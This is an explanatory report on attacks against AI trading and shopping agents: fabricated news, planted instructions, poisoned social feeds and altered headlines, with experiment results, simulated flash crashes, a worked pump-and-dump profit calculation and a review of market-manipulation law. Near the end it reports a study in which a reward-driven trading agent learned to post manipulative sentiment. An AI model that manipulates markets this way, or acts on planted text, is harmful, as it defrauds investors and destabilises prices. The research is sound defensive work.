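The evidence covers only one type of product and models that Anthropic has since replaced, with 50 to 100 trials per condition. The effect was weaker for better-known brands. In tests with both kinds of planted text, Opus's rate fell from 76% to 42% for Apple and from 34% to 20% for Samsung, though the Samsung drop could be due to chance.

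If the effect holds more widely, a dishonest seller could exploit it by planting an instruction that appears to promote a competitor. Distrusting a brand is reasonable when the brand tried to manipulate the agent, but anyone could have put an instruction in a customer review. If a rival planted it, an agent that blames the brand has been misled by false evidence against an honest seller.

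## How fabricated posts and news change a trading agent's decisions

The trading agent that Wang and Saxena call π decides whether to buy, sell or hold based on market data m and text x. Their attacker adds a false text a to x, and the attack succeeds if

π(m, x + a) ≠ π(m, x)

This kind of attack is older than trading agents. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie et al., 2022) attacked three models that predicted share prices from tweets. The attack added retweets that slightly changed the wording of real posts, and the resulting wrong predictions lost money in a trading simulation.

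Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading agents in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). None of the agents both verified a news item's source and checked the item against other outlets. Wang and Saxena then built their own agent to measure how easily false news could mislead it.

### Ten thousand decisions on 15 stocks

The trading agent is told to follow the price trend and makes each decision with a single call to GPT-4o mini. The researchers tested about 10,000 of its decisions on 15 US stocks, including Apple, Tesla and Exxon Mobil. For the main comparison, they wrote 25 false texts and 20 planted instructions, and ran each one ten times on each stock.

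The false texts changed the agent's decision in 61.7% of runs, and the planted instructions changed it in 13.8%. When the researchers repeated the decisions 150 times without planting anything, none of them changed, so random variation can't explain the result. Some of the instructions told the agent to misuse tools it didn't have. Leaving those out raises the rate for instructions to 16.2%, about a quarter of the rate for false texts.

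| What the planted text contained | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| An invented event, such as an arrest | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several sources that seem to agree | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| General sentiment about the share | 50.7% |
| All false texts | 61.7% |
| All planted instructions | 13.8% |

The most effective texts each reported a single invented event. Two of them, one about a chief executive's arrest and the other about a finance chief's resignation, changed the trading agent's decision in every run on all 15 stocks.

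The one-sided evidence category included an instruction to consider nothing else, so it was partly a prompt injection. In the "several sources" category, the sources all appeared in one piece of text, which is a weaker imitation of consensus than the separate fake pages Chen and colleagues used in SearchGEO. The 61.6% is therefore weak evidence of what a network of fake accounts or websites could do.

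### False events and social proof

In another test, Wang and Saxena varied the event that the false text reported. They tried 22 texts on the same 15 stocks, three times each.

| Kind of event | Decisions changed | Most effective example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and law | 67% | Rumour about export controls (87%) |
| Governance and insiders | 64% | Insider buys shares (78%) |
| Corporate actions | 58% | Rumour of a friendly takeover (78%) |
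| Market structure | 54% | Unusual buying of call options (73%) |
| Economic data | 49% | Surprise in the data (49%) |
| Earnings and analysts | 46% | Earnings beat forecasts (71%) |
| Pure narrative | 26% | Upbeat story about the share (29%) |

Texts about investors' mood did worst in both tests, although their rate fell from 51% in the first to 26% in the second. The second test had only two such texts and used a different trading day, so neither figure is precise.

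False news can also be social proof when it reports what other people bought, and some of the most effective fakes did this. They reported that an insider had bought shares, or that there was unusual demand for call options, which pay off if the share rises. Both suggest that well-informed people are buying. These fakes did far better than vague claims about sentiment, much as detailed comparisons of tour companies did better than plain praise in Zendel and colleagues' experiment.

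A false report of an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was also specific, but it changed only 29% of decisions, no more than the upbeat story did.

Fabricated good news changed the agent's decisions more often than matching bad news. False reports of earnings above forecasts changed 71% of decisions, against 22% for earnings below forecasts. Wang and Saxena attribute this to the agent usually having no shares and no plan to buy any. Good news gave it a reason to buy, while bad news often confirmed its decision to do nothing.

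When a false event changed the agent's decision, the new action matched the direction of the news, as an attacker would want, in 474 of 543 cases (87%). In most of the other cases, bad news made the agent cancel a planned purchase instead of selling. With pure narrative, the new action matched the news only 52% of the time.

### Credibility cues

Wang and Saxena also tested whether the agent responded to a claim itself or to the way it was presented. They changed one feature of the wording at a time in five false texts, each about one stock. Removing either the named source or the signs of urgency from the arrest report cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, even though the alleged event stayed the same. Presenting a report as unconfirmed reduced success by 60–80%, while changing its length made little difference.

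The drop to zero comes from one claim about one stock. The researchers ran each version five times, but at a temperature so low that the runs were nearly identical, so the five runs are close to a single observation. They also cite an experiment by Lu and Zhang in which the name of the supposed publisher made no difference to AI forecasters. Credibility cues probably matter to some agents, but it is unclear how much they matter in general.

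The agent checked which company a report was about. When a false report named a company other than the one the agent was considering, the agent changed its decision only 7% of the time. Most of these changes were in decisions about Nvidia, when the agent sometimes reacted to news about other technology companies.

Wang and Saxena added up to 240 genuine headlines to the agent's news, but one false report still changed its decision in every run. The extra headlines were about the wider economy, so none contradicted the report. An article in which the company denied the reported arrest would have been a harder test for the attacker.

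### What the agent was already going to do

How often false texts changed the agent's decision depended more on the stock than on the kind of falsehood. They changed 34% of decisions about Microsoft and 87% of those about Amazon. Part of the variation between stocks came from what the agent would have done without the false texts. It would have bought five of the stocks and done nothing with the other ten. False texts changed 48% of the decisions to buy and 68% of the decisions to do nothing.

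A low success rate may mean only that the fake agreed with the agent's plan. Invented indicators changed 91% of decisions to do nothing but only 12% of planned purchases. The sample that Wang and Saxena print is favourable to the share, so it gives an agent that already plans to buy no reason to change its decision. Invented events had the opposite pattern, changing 69% of decisions to do nothing and 100% of planned purchases.

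The same problem affects a test of whether owning shares changes the agent's response. Eight false texts changed 58% of its decisions when it owned no shares and none when it did. The agent was about to sell the shares it owned anyway, so bad news couldn't change those decisions. Wang and Saxena don't count this result as evidence of robustness.

They also tested the agent in three trading modes. False texts changed 70% of its decisions in aggressive mode, 55% in medium mode and 28% in conservative mode. In conservative mode, the agent trades only when it is highly confident, so false texts never got it to trade the three stocks it would otherwise have left alone. But for the two stocks it planned to buy, they still stopped the purchase 70% of the time.

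### Other models

Wang and Saxena tested five of the strongest false texts on GPT-4o and GPT-5 to see whether better models resist them. They used five stocks and ran each combination three times.

| Model | Invented events | General sentiment | Invented indicators | Sources that seem to agree | All five texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
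| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

The column for invented events covers two of the five texts, and each of the other columns covers one. GPT-4o ignored the false indicators and the simulated agreement, probably because the genuine market data in its context contradicted them, but it had no such data to check a reported arrest against.

The invented events often changed GPT-5's decisions on three of the stocks, but not on the two in which it had no position. Some of GPT-5's 45% overall rate may be random variation, because users can't lower its temperature and Wang and Saxena checked for random changes only with GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the strongest models of late 2026 could do better.

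In most of the tests, a label marked the false text as adversarial. To test the label's effect, the researchers removed it from 12 of their most effective texts and placed them at the top of the news. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the text was labelled, but did so in 46% of runs without the label. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 34% to 60%, while GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed at around 70% in both cases. The text's position changed along with the label, so either could have caused the difference. Still, an agent that resists labelled fakes in a test may not resist them in a real news feed.

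The agent was also unusually simple. It had no tools, so it couldn't search for a second report of the arrest. The agents that customers connect to their brokers can often search, though Bi and colleagues found that search agents rarely look for independent evidence unless someone warns them. But the false texts were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted them to the agent might succeed more often.

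### Hostile posts among genuine ones

Opinions may influence an agent more when there are many of them. Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, filled part of an agent's social media feed with hostile posts. In their main system, which runs on GPT-4o mini, three analyst agents study social media, news and company accounts, and a coordinator combines their reports into a trading decision. The system traded Apple shares for the month of November 2021.

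The researchers varied how many of the posts read by the social media analyst were fake, from 15% to 75%. One attacker posted praise and criticism at random, and the other posted only criticism. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the month's return, averaged over five runs.

| System and attack | 15% fake | 45% fake | 75% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, random posts | +2.0 | +2.3 | +1.7 |
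| Team, negative posts | −0.6 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Single agent, negative posts | −5.2 | −5.7 | −5.4 |
| Team with two coordinators, negative posts | −0.3 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| Team with bullish and bearish coordinators, negative posts | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.3 |

Random posts did no harm, presumably because the praise and criticism roughly cancelled out. Negative posts hurt the standard team much more once they made up 30% or more of what the analyst read. The analyst became much more pessimistic, but the coordinator's forecasts shifted only about half as far because the other two analysts had read genuine material. The single agent had no other analysts to offset the fake posts, and it lost more than five points even when 15% of the posts were fake.

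Sua and colleagues found the same pattern with a small Qwen model. But the test covered only Apple's stock in one month, when the price rose by about 10%, so pessimism was expensive. If the price had fallen, the same posts might have saved the agents money.

Compared with Wang and Saxena's results, this suggests that an attacker needs many posts to spread a mood but perhaps only one to report an arrest, although the two experiments measure different things. Sua and colleagues also assumed that the fake posts would get into the feed, and getting them there is much of a real attacker's work.

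Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested both fake news and planted instructions on a team of agents running mainly on GPT-4.1. The team traded four technology stocks and bitcoin on 61 days in early 2026. The researchers either replaced 10% of the news articles with fabricated ones or added instructions to 10% of the Reddit posts. They used a stricter definition of success than Wang and Saxena:

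success rate = days when the attack produced the trade the attacker wanted / days when the agents would otherwise have decided differently

By this measure, fake news succeeded 22% of the time when the attacker wanted a sale and 19% when the attacker wanted a purchase. Planted instructions succeeded 30% and 24% of the time, respectively. The differences between the two attacks were small enough to be due to chance, and the fake news went to a different analyst from the instructions. Wang and Saxena, by contrast, found false news far more effective than instructions. The safest conclusion is that this large advantage doesn't hold for every trading system.

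More fake news helped the attacker, but with diminishing returns. When the attacker wanted the agent to make a purchase, raising the fake share of the articles from 10% to 40% increased the success rate from 19% to 28%. Raising it to 80% increased the success rate only to 30%.

Na and colleagues also tested a team of three analysts that decides by majority vote. Fake news sent to one analyst caused a sale only 0.7% of the time but a purchase 44% of the time. Purchases were easier to cause because at least one of the other analysts often wanted to buy already, so the deceived analyst's vote was enough for a majority.

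### Altering published headlines

An attacker who controls a publisher's headlines can deceive an agent without publishing anything that looks false to people. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) simulated this with a trading program that combines a price forecast with a language model's rating of the day's headlines. The program traded ten large US stocks over 14 months and earned 19.2% without an attack, compared with 7.9% for a version that ignored the news.

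The simulated attacker altered the headlines about one company on one day. One attack replaced some letters in the company's name with lookalikes from another alphabet. The headline looked normal to people, but the language model FinBERT failed to match it to the right stock 99% of the time. The other attack added bad news that people could not see, and it reversed the model's rating of 66% of headlines.

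An agent can be misled by missing news as well as by false news. The hidden bad news is false evidence, but the lookalike letters only keep the agent from using a true headline.

Rizvani and colleagues simulated about 8,000 combinations of stock, day and attack. In the worst case, the attack cut the program's return by 17.7 percentage points, to 1.5%. They describe this in their summary as a loss of annual return, but the simulation measured the total return over 14 months. The average loss was 3.7 points for the lookalike letters and 3.2 for the hidden text. One changed trade affects how much cash the program has for later ones, so the effects can grow over time or reverse. In the best case for the program, the attack raised its return by 4.6 points.

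The effect varied widely by model. The lookalike letters changed the total return by an average of 4.5 points in either direction with FinBERT, 2.0 with GPT-5 and 0.5 with OpenAI's o3, which often recognised and corrected them.

This attack requires a dishonest editor or a break-in between the publisher and the trader, which is much harder to arrange than a post on X. Even so, when Rizvani and colleagues asked 27 finance professionals whether manipulated news could cause an AI system to make a wrong trade, 15 called it somewhat realistic and nine very realistic.

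### Attackers with access to the agent

Some experiments give the attacker access that no outsider would normally have. In *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an attacking AI system makes small changes to real financial news, then learns from the trading agent's reactions which changes work best. It also edits the agent's standing instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence.

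Over 60 days of bitcoin trading, the attack changed 16 decisions, or 27%. Fake items made up 69% of the news the agent retrieved. Without the edits to the agent's instructions, the attack still changed 14 decisions, so most of the effect seems to come from the news. When Liu and colleagues gave the agent a summary of recent price patterns to compare with the news, the number of changed decisions fell from 16 to 11. These differences are only a few days each, so they are only suggestive.

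In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) let the attacker change almost anything, including the agent's news, tools, instructions and records. They tested each change over one month of trading in about 100 US stocks. An agent that chose its own tools earned 11.6% with genuine news, 7.8% without news and 5.3% with fake news.

A second type of agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.8% with fake news. Yan and colleagues consider it more resistant, but they report no result for it with genuine news, so the comparison is incomplete.

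Tampering with this second agent's records did far more damage. The false records showed that it still owned shares it had already sold, so it kept selling them. This left it with a large bet against a rising market, and it lost 61% of its money. A public post could not have done this directly, because the attack required changing the agent's own account records.

Na and colleagues found a similar gap between outside and inside access. They got the trade they wanted only 31% of the time even when they controlled 80% of the news, but at least 95% of the time when they planted an override in the input of the risk manager, the agent that made the trading team's final decision.

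The table compares what the attackers could do.

| Experiment | What the attacker could change | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One added public text | None |
| Sua and colleagues | 15–75% of the social media posts read | The posts always got into the feed |
| Na and colleagues, outside attacker | 10–80% of news articles, or 10% of Reddit posts | None |
| Rizvani and colleagues | One company's headlines on one day | Access to the headlines before the program read them |
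| Liu and colleagues | Fake news added every day | Feedback from the agent and access to its instructions |
| Na and colleagues, inside attacker | The instructions or input of one agent in the team | Access to the system |
| Yan and colleagues | News, tools, instructions and account records | Access to the system |

Wang and Saxena's attacker is among the weakest here but has the highest success rate for false news. That rate doesn't show that a single post is more powerful than the other attacks, because Wang and Saxena tested an agent working alone and counted any changed decision as a success. Na and colleagues attacked a team of agents and counted only the trade that the attacker wanted.

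### Changed decisions and lost money

A deceived agent doesn't always lose money. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of trading in six stocks, using $10,000 of the customer's money and $10,000 borrowed. On average, a single false text left the account slightly better off, by $30 if the text was favourable to the stock and $125 if it was unfavourable.

A campaign that repeated favourable texts left the account $1,309 better off on average. Most of this gain came from one stock, Micron, whose price rose sharply. The campaign also deepened the account's worst fall in value by 7.9 percentage points. Repeated false bad news cost the account $309 on average. The attacker chose the direction of the trades, but whether they made money depended on how prices moved.

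Attacks also did little or no financial harm in two other experiments. Liu and colleagues' attack reduced the bitcoin agent's return only from 23.5% to 22.3%, while three weaker attacks raised it to between 40% and 53%. In Na and colleagues' simulation with $100,000, each attempt to plant fake news raised the victim's final balance by an average of just $4.

A sustained attack can cost more than those small averages suggest. Without fake news, Na and colleagues' voting team beat buying and holding the same assets by 12.3 percentage points. When fake news kept encouraging it to buy, its lead shrank to 0.3 points. The account's owner might not notice anything wrong, because the account would still be keeping up with the market.

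An attacker who trades ahead of the agent can profit even if the victim loses nothing. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, each favourable text led the agent to commit about 80% of its buying power.

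## How deceived agents can move a market price

When deceived agents trade, their orders change the share price, and someone who bought or sold beforehand can gain from the change.

### From a false post to a profit

In a *pump and dump*, someone buys shares, spreads false or exaggerated good news about them, and sells after other buyers have raised the price. Spreading false bad news can also make money for a *short seller*, who borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price.

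In 2018 a false report alleged that the real estate company Farmland Partners had fabricated 310% of its previous year's earnings. The share price fell more than 40% in a day. People behind the report had taken short positions before it came out, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets*.

A simple relation connects orders to prices:

change in price = λ × (shares bought − shares sold)

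The part in brackets is the *net order flow*, the number of shares that impatient traders buy at whatever price they can get, minus the number they sell that way. λ (lambda) is the *price impact*, the amount by which each share of net buying raises the price. It is tiny for a heavily traded stock, because many people are ready to take the other side of a trade, and larger for a thinly traded one.

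Suppose a share costs $20 and λ is $0.000002, so that net purchases of a million shares raise the price by $2. An attacker buys 20,000 shares and posts a false takeover story. Deceived traders then buy 800,000 shares, which raises the price by $1.60, and the attacker sells. The attacker's purchase raises the price by four cents, and the sale lowers it by the same amount.

profit = attacker's shares × λ × deceived traders' shares = 20,000 × $0.000002 × 800,000 = $32,000

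The attacker's profit is zero before trading costs if nobody believes the story. If everybody believes it and the price later returns to $20, the deceived traders will have paid roughly 84 cents too much per share and lost about $670,000 in total. Most of that money goes to whoever happened to sell to them, so their losses can be many times larger than the attacker's profit.

People rarely all react to a false post at once. Some hesitate, look for a second source or are away from their screens, and others sell because they think the news is wrong. Wang and Saxena argue that this disagreement normally keeps a false post from moving the price much. Agents that read the same feed and run on similar models may disagree far less.

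### From one agent to a thousand

Each favourable false text led Wang and Saxena's trading agent to place about $16,000 in orders. A thousand similar agents would place about $16 million in orders in the same direction, enough to buy the 800,000 shares in the example above.

This extrapolation from one agent assumes that the accounts are the same size, that the agents all read the post at the same time and believe it, and that nobody trades against them.

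The price relation also fails if the crowd is large enough. Wang and Saxena estimate that a $16,000 order in a thinly traded stock would cost the agent $5–20 in *slippage*, the gap between the expected price and the price it got. If λ stayed constant, a thousand such orders would raise the price by 60–250%, but existing shareholders would start selling long before then, which would limit the rise.

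The two-month backtest could not measure how deceived agents move prices, because the agent traded at historical prices that its orders did not affect. In a real market, a crowd of deceived agents would also pay the higher prices that their own buying caused. The backtest results varied widely by stock. Repeated false good news left the account trading Micron $4,904 better off than it would have been without the attack, but left the one trading Apple $698 worse off.

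### A simulated crash

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, by the same two researchers, adds the crowd of agents missing from their earlier study. The researchers first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade when they own 300 shares and read an unsourced headline about an SEC investigation into the company's accounts. Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold every time, almost always the whole position. GPT-4o mini had reacted to such a report much less often, but it usually had no shares to sell.

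The researchers then put up to 800 agents with these habits into a simulated market for a share worth $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. *Value traders* opposed them by buying below $100 and selling above it, at 80 shares per second for each dollar of mispricing. λ started at $0.0004 per share and could rise fivefold when the price was swinging.

The speed of the selling mattered as much as its size. When one seller sold 120,000 shares steadily over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price fell by only 2.6%, because the value traders could absorb sales at that rate once the price was about $2.50 too low. Four hundred agents together owned the same number of shares, but after the false headline they sold whole positions within about four minutes, and the price fell by around 9.6%.

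The price recovered within minutes, but the agents' owners still lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings. A short seller who had posted the headline could have bought back shares from them near the bottom.

The researchers defined a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. The headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, over 90% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. They also changed the assumptions one at a time, which helps check the $16 million extrapolation. The table shows the share of runs with DeepSeek agents that had a flash crash.

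| Change to the simulation | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Agents own different numbers of shares | 100% | 100% |
| Only half the agents see the headline | 0% | 100% |
| Value traders trade twice as much | 0% | 100% |
| Agents follow five different investing styles | 4% | 100% |
| Agents decide at different intervals, from 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

Most of these changes only raised the number of agents needed to cause a crash. Having agents decide at different intervals helped most because it spread out their orders, but 600 such agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented every crash with 200 agents but none with 400.

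The number of agents needed also grows with market depth. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash every time. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts Robinhood had reported by September 2026.

But those 1,500 agents would all have to own the same stock. Stocks that many customers own tend to be heavily traded, which makes their prices harder to move, and few agents are likely to own an obscure stock. The danger is probably greatest for a small company that has suddenly become popular. Unlike some real agents, the simulated agents also could not search for a second report.

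### Hoaxes in real markets

On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. According to Wang and Saxena, the S&P 500 index of large US companies lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

The case shows that one false post can move a whole market, though this one came from a trusted news agency's account. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated traders read the post, so we can't infer from this case how many agents would have to be deceived to cause a similar crash today.

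*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested how current models react to this tweet and other hoaxes, including a false report in 2023 of an explosion at the Pentagon and a fake press release in 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes. All three models sold all their shares every time they read the Emulex release.

When the researchers replaced Obama's name with "the President" in the false AP tweet from the 2013 hack, DeepSeek sold in 99% of its responses and Gemini in 96%. With the original name, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other answers mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini's caution seems to have come from recall of the hoax rather than an assessment of the claim, so it won't help with a new hoax.

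Luna kept its shares in 318 of 324 responses to the two explosion reports, usually because the reports were unconfirmed. In the simulated market, 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents caused a crash in every run after either report, while Luna agents caused none. However, Luna did not show the same caution with the Emulex press release.

The accounting researchers Austin Moss and Betty Liu studied 125,475 articles from websites such as Seeking Alpha, where members of the public write about stocks. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's summary of the study, people who wrote fake articles tended to choose companies that had complex accounts and gave investors little guidance. They published more in the days before quarterly results, when uncertainty was high and many people were paying attention. The fake articles lost their influence once the results came out.

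Investors may most want an AI's opinion on companies that are hard to understand. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites research that found that one-sided orders became more common after ChatGPT's launch for shares in companies with hard-to-read reports. This is consistent with investors making the same mistakes because they relied on the same models, but it does not show that fake news misled them.

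### How alike agents are

Mistakes matter less to a market if they cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separate each agent's trades into a part that responds to the gap between price and true value and a leftover part. If N agents' leftover parts each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

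Adding agents reduces the variance from their independent errors but not the variance from errors they share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a thousand agents varies about as much as the average of two independent traders.

The researchers compared seven models in 64 trading scenarios. About half of a single model's variance was shared with the other models, so averaging across even a very large group of them would remove only about half of the variance. More capable models behaved more alike, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. If this holds generally, customers who choose different AI providers won't diversify the market much. But seven models are a small sample, and the scenarios did not test reactions to false posts.

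In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues put agents into a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. When the agents had honest information, adding more of them brought the price closer to the share's true value. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments per round saying that the displayed estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high. In a market made up entirely of agents, the average pricing error was then five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders.

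Agents that always traded in the right direction after neutral comments did so in only 42–68% of their trades after false ones, depending on the model. Because the false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, false evidence alone might have had a smaller effect.

*Herding*, in the sense of copying other traders, may be less of a problem. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models usually traded close to the asset's underlying value in a type of experimental market where people often create price bubbles. The models' final portfolio values were also more similar than people's.

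These results are compatible with the simulated crash, because agents that ignore each other can still sell together if they all read the same false headline. How often this happens outside the laboratory is unknown, since none of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* measures herding in live trading by agents.

### Agents that post as well as trade

The person spreading the false news could also use an agent to do it. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulated nine agents trading a share worth $28 and sending each other messages. Two "influencers" tried to manipulate the price, and four "herd followers" were open to social influence. The influencers called the share undervalued, the followers repeated this and bought, and the price reached $30.80 by the third of five rounds. The influencers then called the share overvalued, and the price fell as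 the others sold.

One agent had warned from the start that the share was overvalued, but the followers kept buying. Two value investors profited by selling to them at the peak. The simulation reproduces a pump and dump, but it is weak evidence that ordinary trading agents would follow a crowd, because the followers' role made them easy to influence. Lopez-Lira found that agents stick to their assigned strategies even when they lose money. He also warns that many agents built on similar models could respond to the same conditions in the same way, which may be a greater concern because it doesn't require herd followers.

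In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) tested whether a trading agent could learn to manipulate without being told to. The agent learned by trial and error and was rewarded only for increasing the value of its portfolio. At each step it chose how many shares to trade and a number between −1 and 1. A language model turned that number into a gloomy or enthusiastic post about the stock. A second agent read these posts along with others in its feed and traded on their overall mood.

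Byrd ran both agents in a simulated exchange that replayed real orders for eight stocks and one fund. When the trader could post, its average daily profit rose 50%, from about $533 to $803. The second agent's average loss rose 14%, from about $17 to $20.

The second agent's extra loss of less than $3 can't account for the trader's extra profit of $270. Most of that profit must have come from other orders in the market, perhaps because the second agent's trades shifted the price. The extra profit could also be due to chance, because profits varied by thousands of dollars between runs. Byrd did not test the trader's posting on market data it had not trained on, so it is unclear whether the trick would work on a new day.

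The trader had no information about what its second number did. If the effect is real, an agent that someone asks only to make money could end up manipulating the market.

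## Market manipulation law when the deceived trader is a machine

Lying about a share to sell it is illegal in the US, the EU and the UK. But most of the rules were written before trading agents existed, and courts have struggled with cases in which the losing trader was a computer program.

Suppose a promoter buys shares in a small, thinly traded company and posts fifty testimonials under fifty invented names. The promoter poses in some as a customer who has doubled their orders and in others as an investor who has just bought shares. Trading agents read the posts and buy, and the promoter sells to them at the higher price.

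### US law

Two sections of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 cover this conduct. Section 9(a) lists specific kinds of manipulation. One is a series of trades that moves a share's price or makes the share look actively traded, if the trader means to get others to buy or sell. Another, in section 9(a)(4), is a false statement by a buyer or seller who wants to induce trades and knows, or has reasonable ground to believe, that the statement is false.

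Section 10(b) is broader. It prohibits any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" that breaks an SEC rule. The main rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits schemes to defraud, false statements of material fact, misleading omissions, and practices that work as a fraud "upon any person". A fact is *material* if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

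Under Rule 10b-5, the SEC must prove *scienter*, which means intent to deceive or, according to the federal appeals courts, extreme recklessness. The SEC doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the lie or lost money. Criminal prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted wilfully.

Private plaintiffs must also prove that they relied on the lie and that it caused their loss. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court let courts presume that a public lie affected the share price and that investors relied on that price. The presumption applies only to shares that trade in an efficient market, so it may not cover a thinly traded stock. Investors can also sue under Section 9 without proving reliance, but they must show that the defendant acted wilfully and that the manipulation affected the price they paid.

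The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) modelled its commodities rule, Rule 180.1, on Rule 10b-5, and courts have applied Rule 180.1 to crypto-assets. The CFTC can also bring a traditional price manipulation case, but it must then show that the trader could influence the price, intended to make it artificial, and succeeded.

### EU and UK law

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation in Article 12 and bans it, including attempts, in Article 15. Article 12(1)(c) covers spreading information, online or elsewhere, that is likely to give misleading signals about an investment's supply, demand or price. It applies only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false or misleading.

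Article 12 also covers people who buy an investment, give an opinion about it in the media, and profit from the effect on its price without properly disclosing their stake. The opinion doesn't have to be false. Another provision covers trades that give misleading signals or hold a price at an artificial level, and its text contains no reference to intent.

Regulators enforcing these rules don't have to show that anyone relied on the information or lost money. A separate directive requires most member states to make serious, intentional manipulation a crime. Whether victims can get compensation depends on national law. Article 91 of the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has applied a very similar ban to crypto-assets since December 2024.

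The UK kept its own version of the Market Abuse Regulation, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces. The Financial Services Act 2012 also creates criminal offences. Section 89 covers knowingly or recklessly false statements made to induce someone to trade, and section 90 covers creating a false impression of an investment's market or value.

| Rule | State of mind | Effect on price | Reliance |
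|---|---|---|---|
| Section 9(a)(4), US | Knew or had reasonable ground to believe the statement was false, and wanted to induce trades | Only in private lawsuits | Not required |
| Rule 10b-5, US | Intent to deceive or extreme recklessness | Not required, but private plaintiffs must show that the lie caused their loss | Only in private lawsuits |
| Article 12(1)(c), EU and UK | Knew or ought to have known the information was misleading | A likely misleading signal is enough | Not required |
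| Section 89, UK | Knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and intended to induce trades or was reckless about doing so | Not required | Not required |

### The promoter's liability

A regulator would have a strong case against the promoter under any of these rules. The claims about customers' orders and investors' purchases are false statements of fact, and a reasonable investor would want to know about both. Buying first, inventing fifty names and then selling is good evidence of intent. A mere prediction that the share will double would be harder to challenge, because the law treats opinions more leniently, but the promoter would still have lied about how many people held that opinion. In practice, finding out who wrote the posts may be the hardest task.

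US prosecutors already bring similar cases when the victims are people. In 2025 they charged seven people over an alleged scheme involving China Liberal Education Holdings, a small company listed on Nasdaq. According to prosecutors, promoters posed as investment advisers on social media and persuaded people to buy shares that the schemers were selling. The authorities seized about $214 million.

An investor whose agent bought the promoter's shares would find it harder to sue. If the *Basic* presumption didn't apply, the investor would have to prove reliance directly. Reliance may be easier to prove when an agent did the buying, because a log can show that the testimonials were in the agent's context just before it bought, while people rarely have a record of what they read. But if each investor had to prove reliance from a separate log, a court might refuse to let them sue as a group, and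 few individual losses would be large enough to justify suing alone.

### The argument over deceiving a program

Some defendants argue that exploiting a program isn't fraud. In 1903 an English judge defined deceiving as inducing a man to believe that something false is true, and a simple program doesn't believe anything. The program's owner also chose how it would respond to the market. On this view, someone who finds a profitable way to trade against the program has only outwitted its owner.

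The opposing view is that a program is a tool and the victim is the person whose money it spends. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 settled this point for criminal fraud. Under section 2, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a device designed to respond to communications, even if no human is involved.

Other countries have left the question to their courts. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names the two day traders in Norway's case as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. Each independently noticed that a trading robot changed its prices after every trade, however small. The robot belonged to Timber Hill, a unit of Interactive Brokers, and quoted prices for several thinly traded shares throughout the day.

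Each trader first bought a fairly large block of shares from the robot, which then raised its prices. He then made several small purchases, and the robot raised its prices after each one. Once its buying price was high enough, he sold everything back to it. The sequence usually took a few minutes, and it also worked in reverse. Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances and the other with 30. Before fees, they made about 243,000 and 156,000 kroner.

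Norway's Supreme Court acquitted the traders by three votes to two (Norges Høyesterett, 2012). All five judges agreed that the trades met the legal definition of manipulation. The traders made the small purchases to create a price swing, so their trades gave misleading signals about demand and produced an artificial price. It didn't matter that the trades were real and sometimes lost money.

The majority acquitted them anyway, under a general principle that conduct is lawful if it falls within a criminal statute's wording but outside what lawmakers intended to cover. The traders had given no false information and had acted openly. Expert witnesses said the market generally accepted such trading. The sums were small, and the trading had little potential to harm the wider market. Timber Hill also stopped its irrational price changes, which made the market more efficient. The majority added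 that a firm might knowingly accept a flaw in its robot because fixing it would cost more than the losses. Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, reached this result with some doubt.
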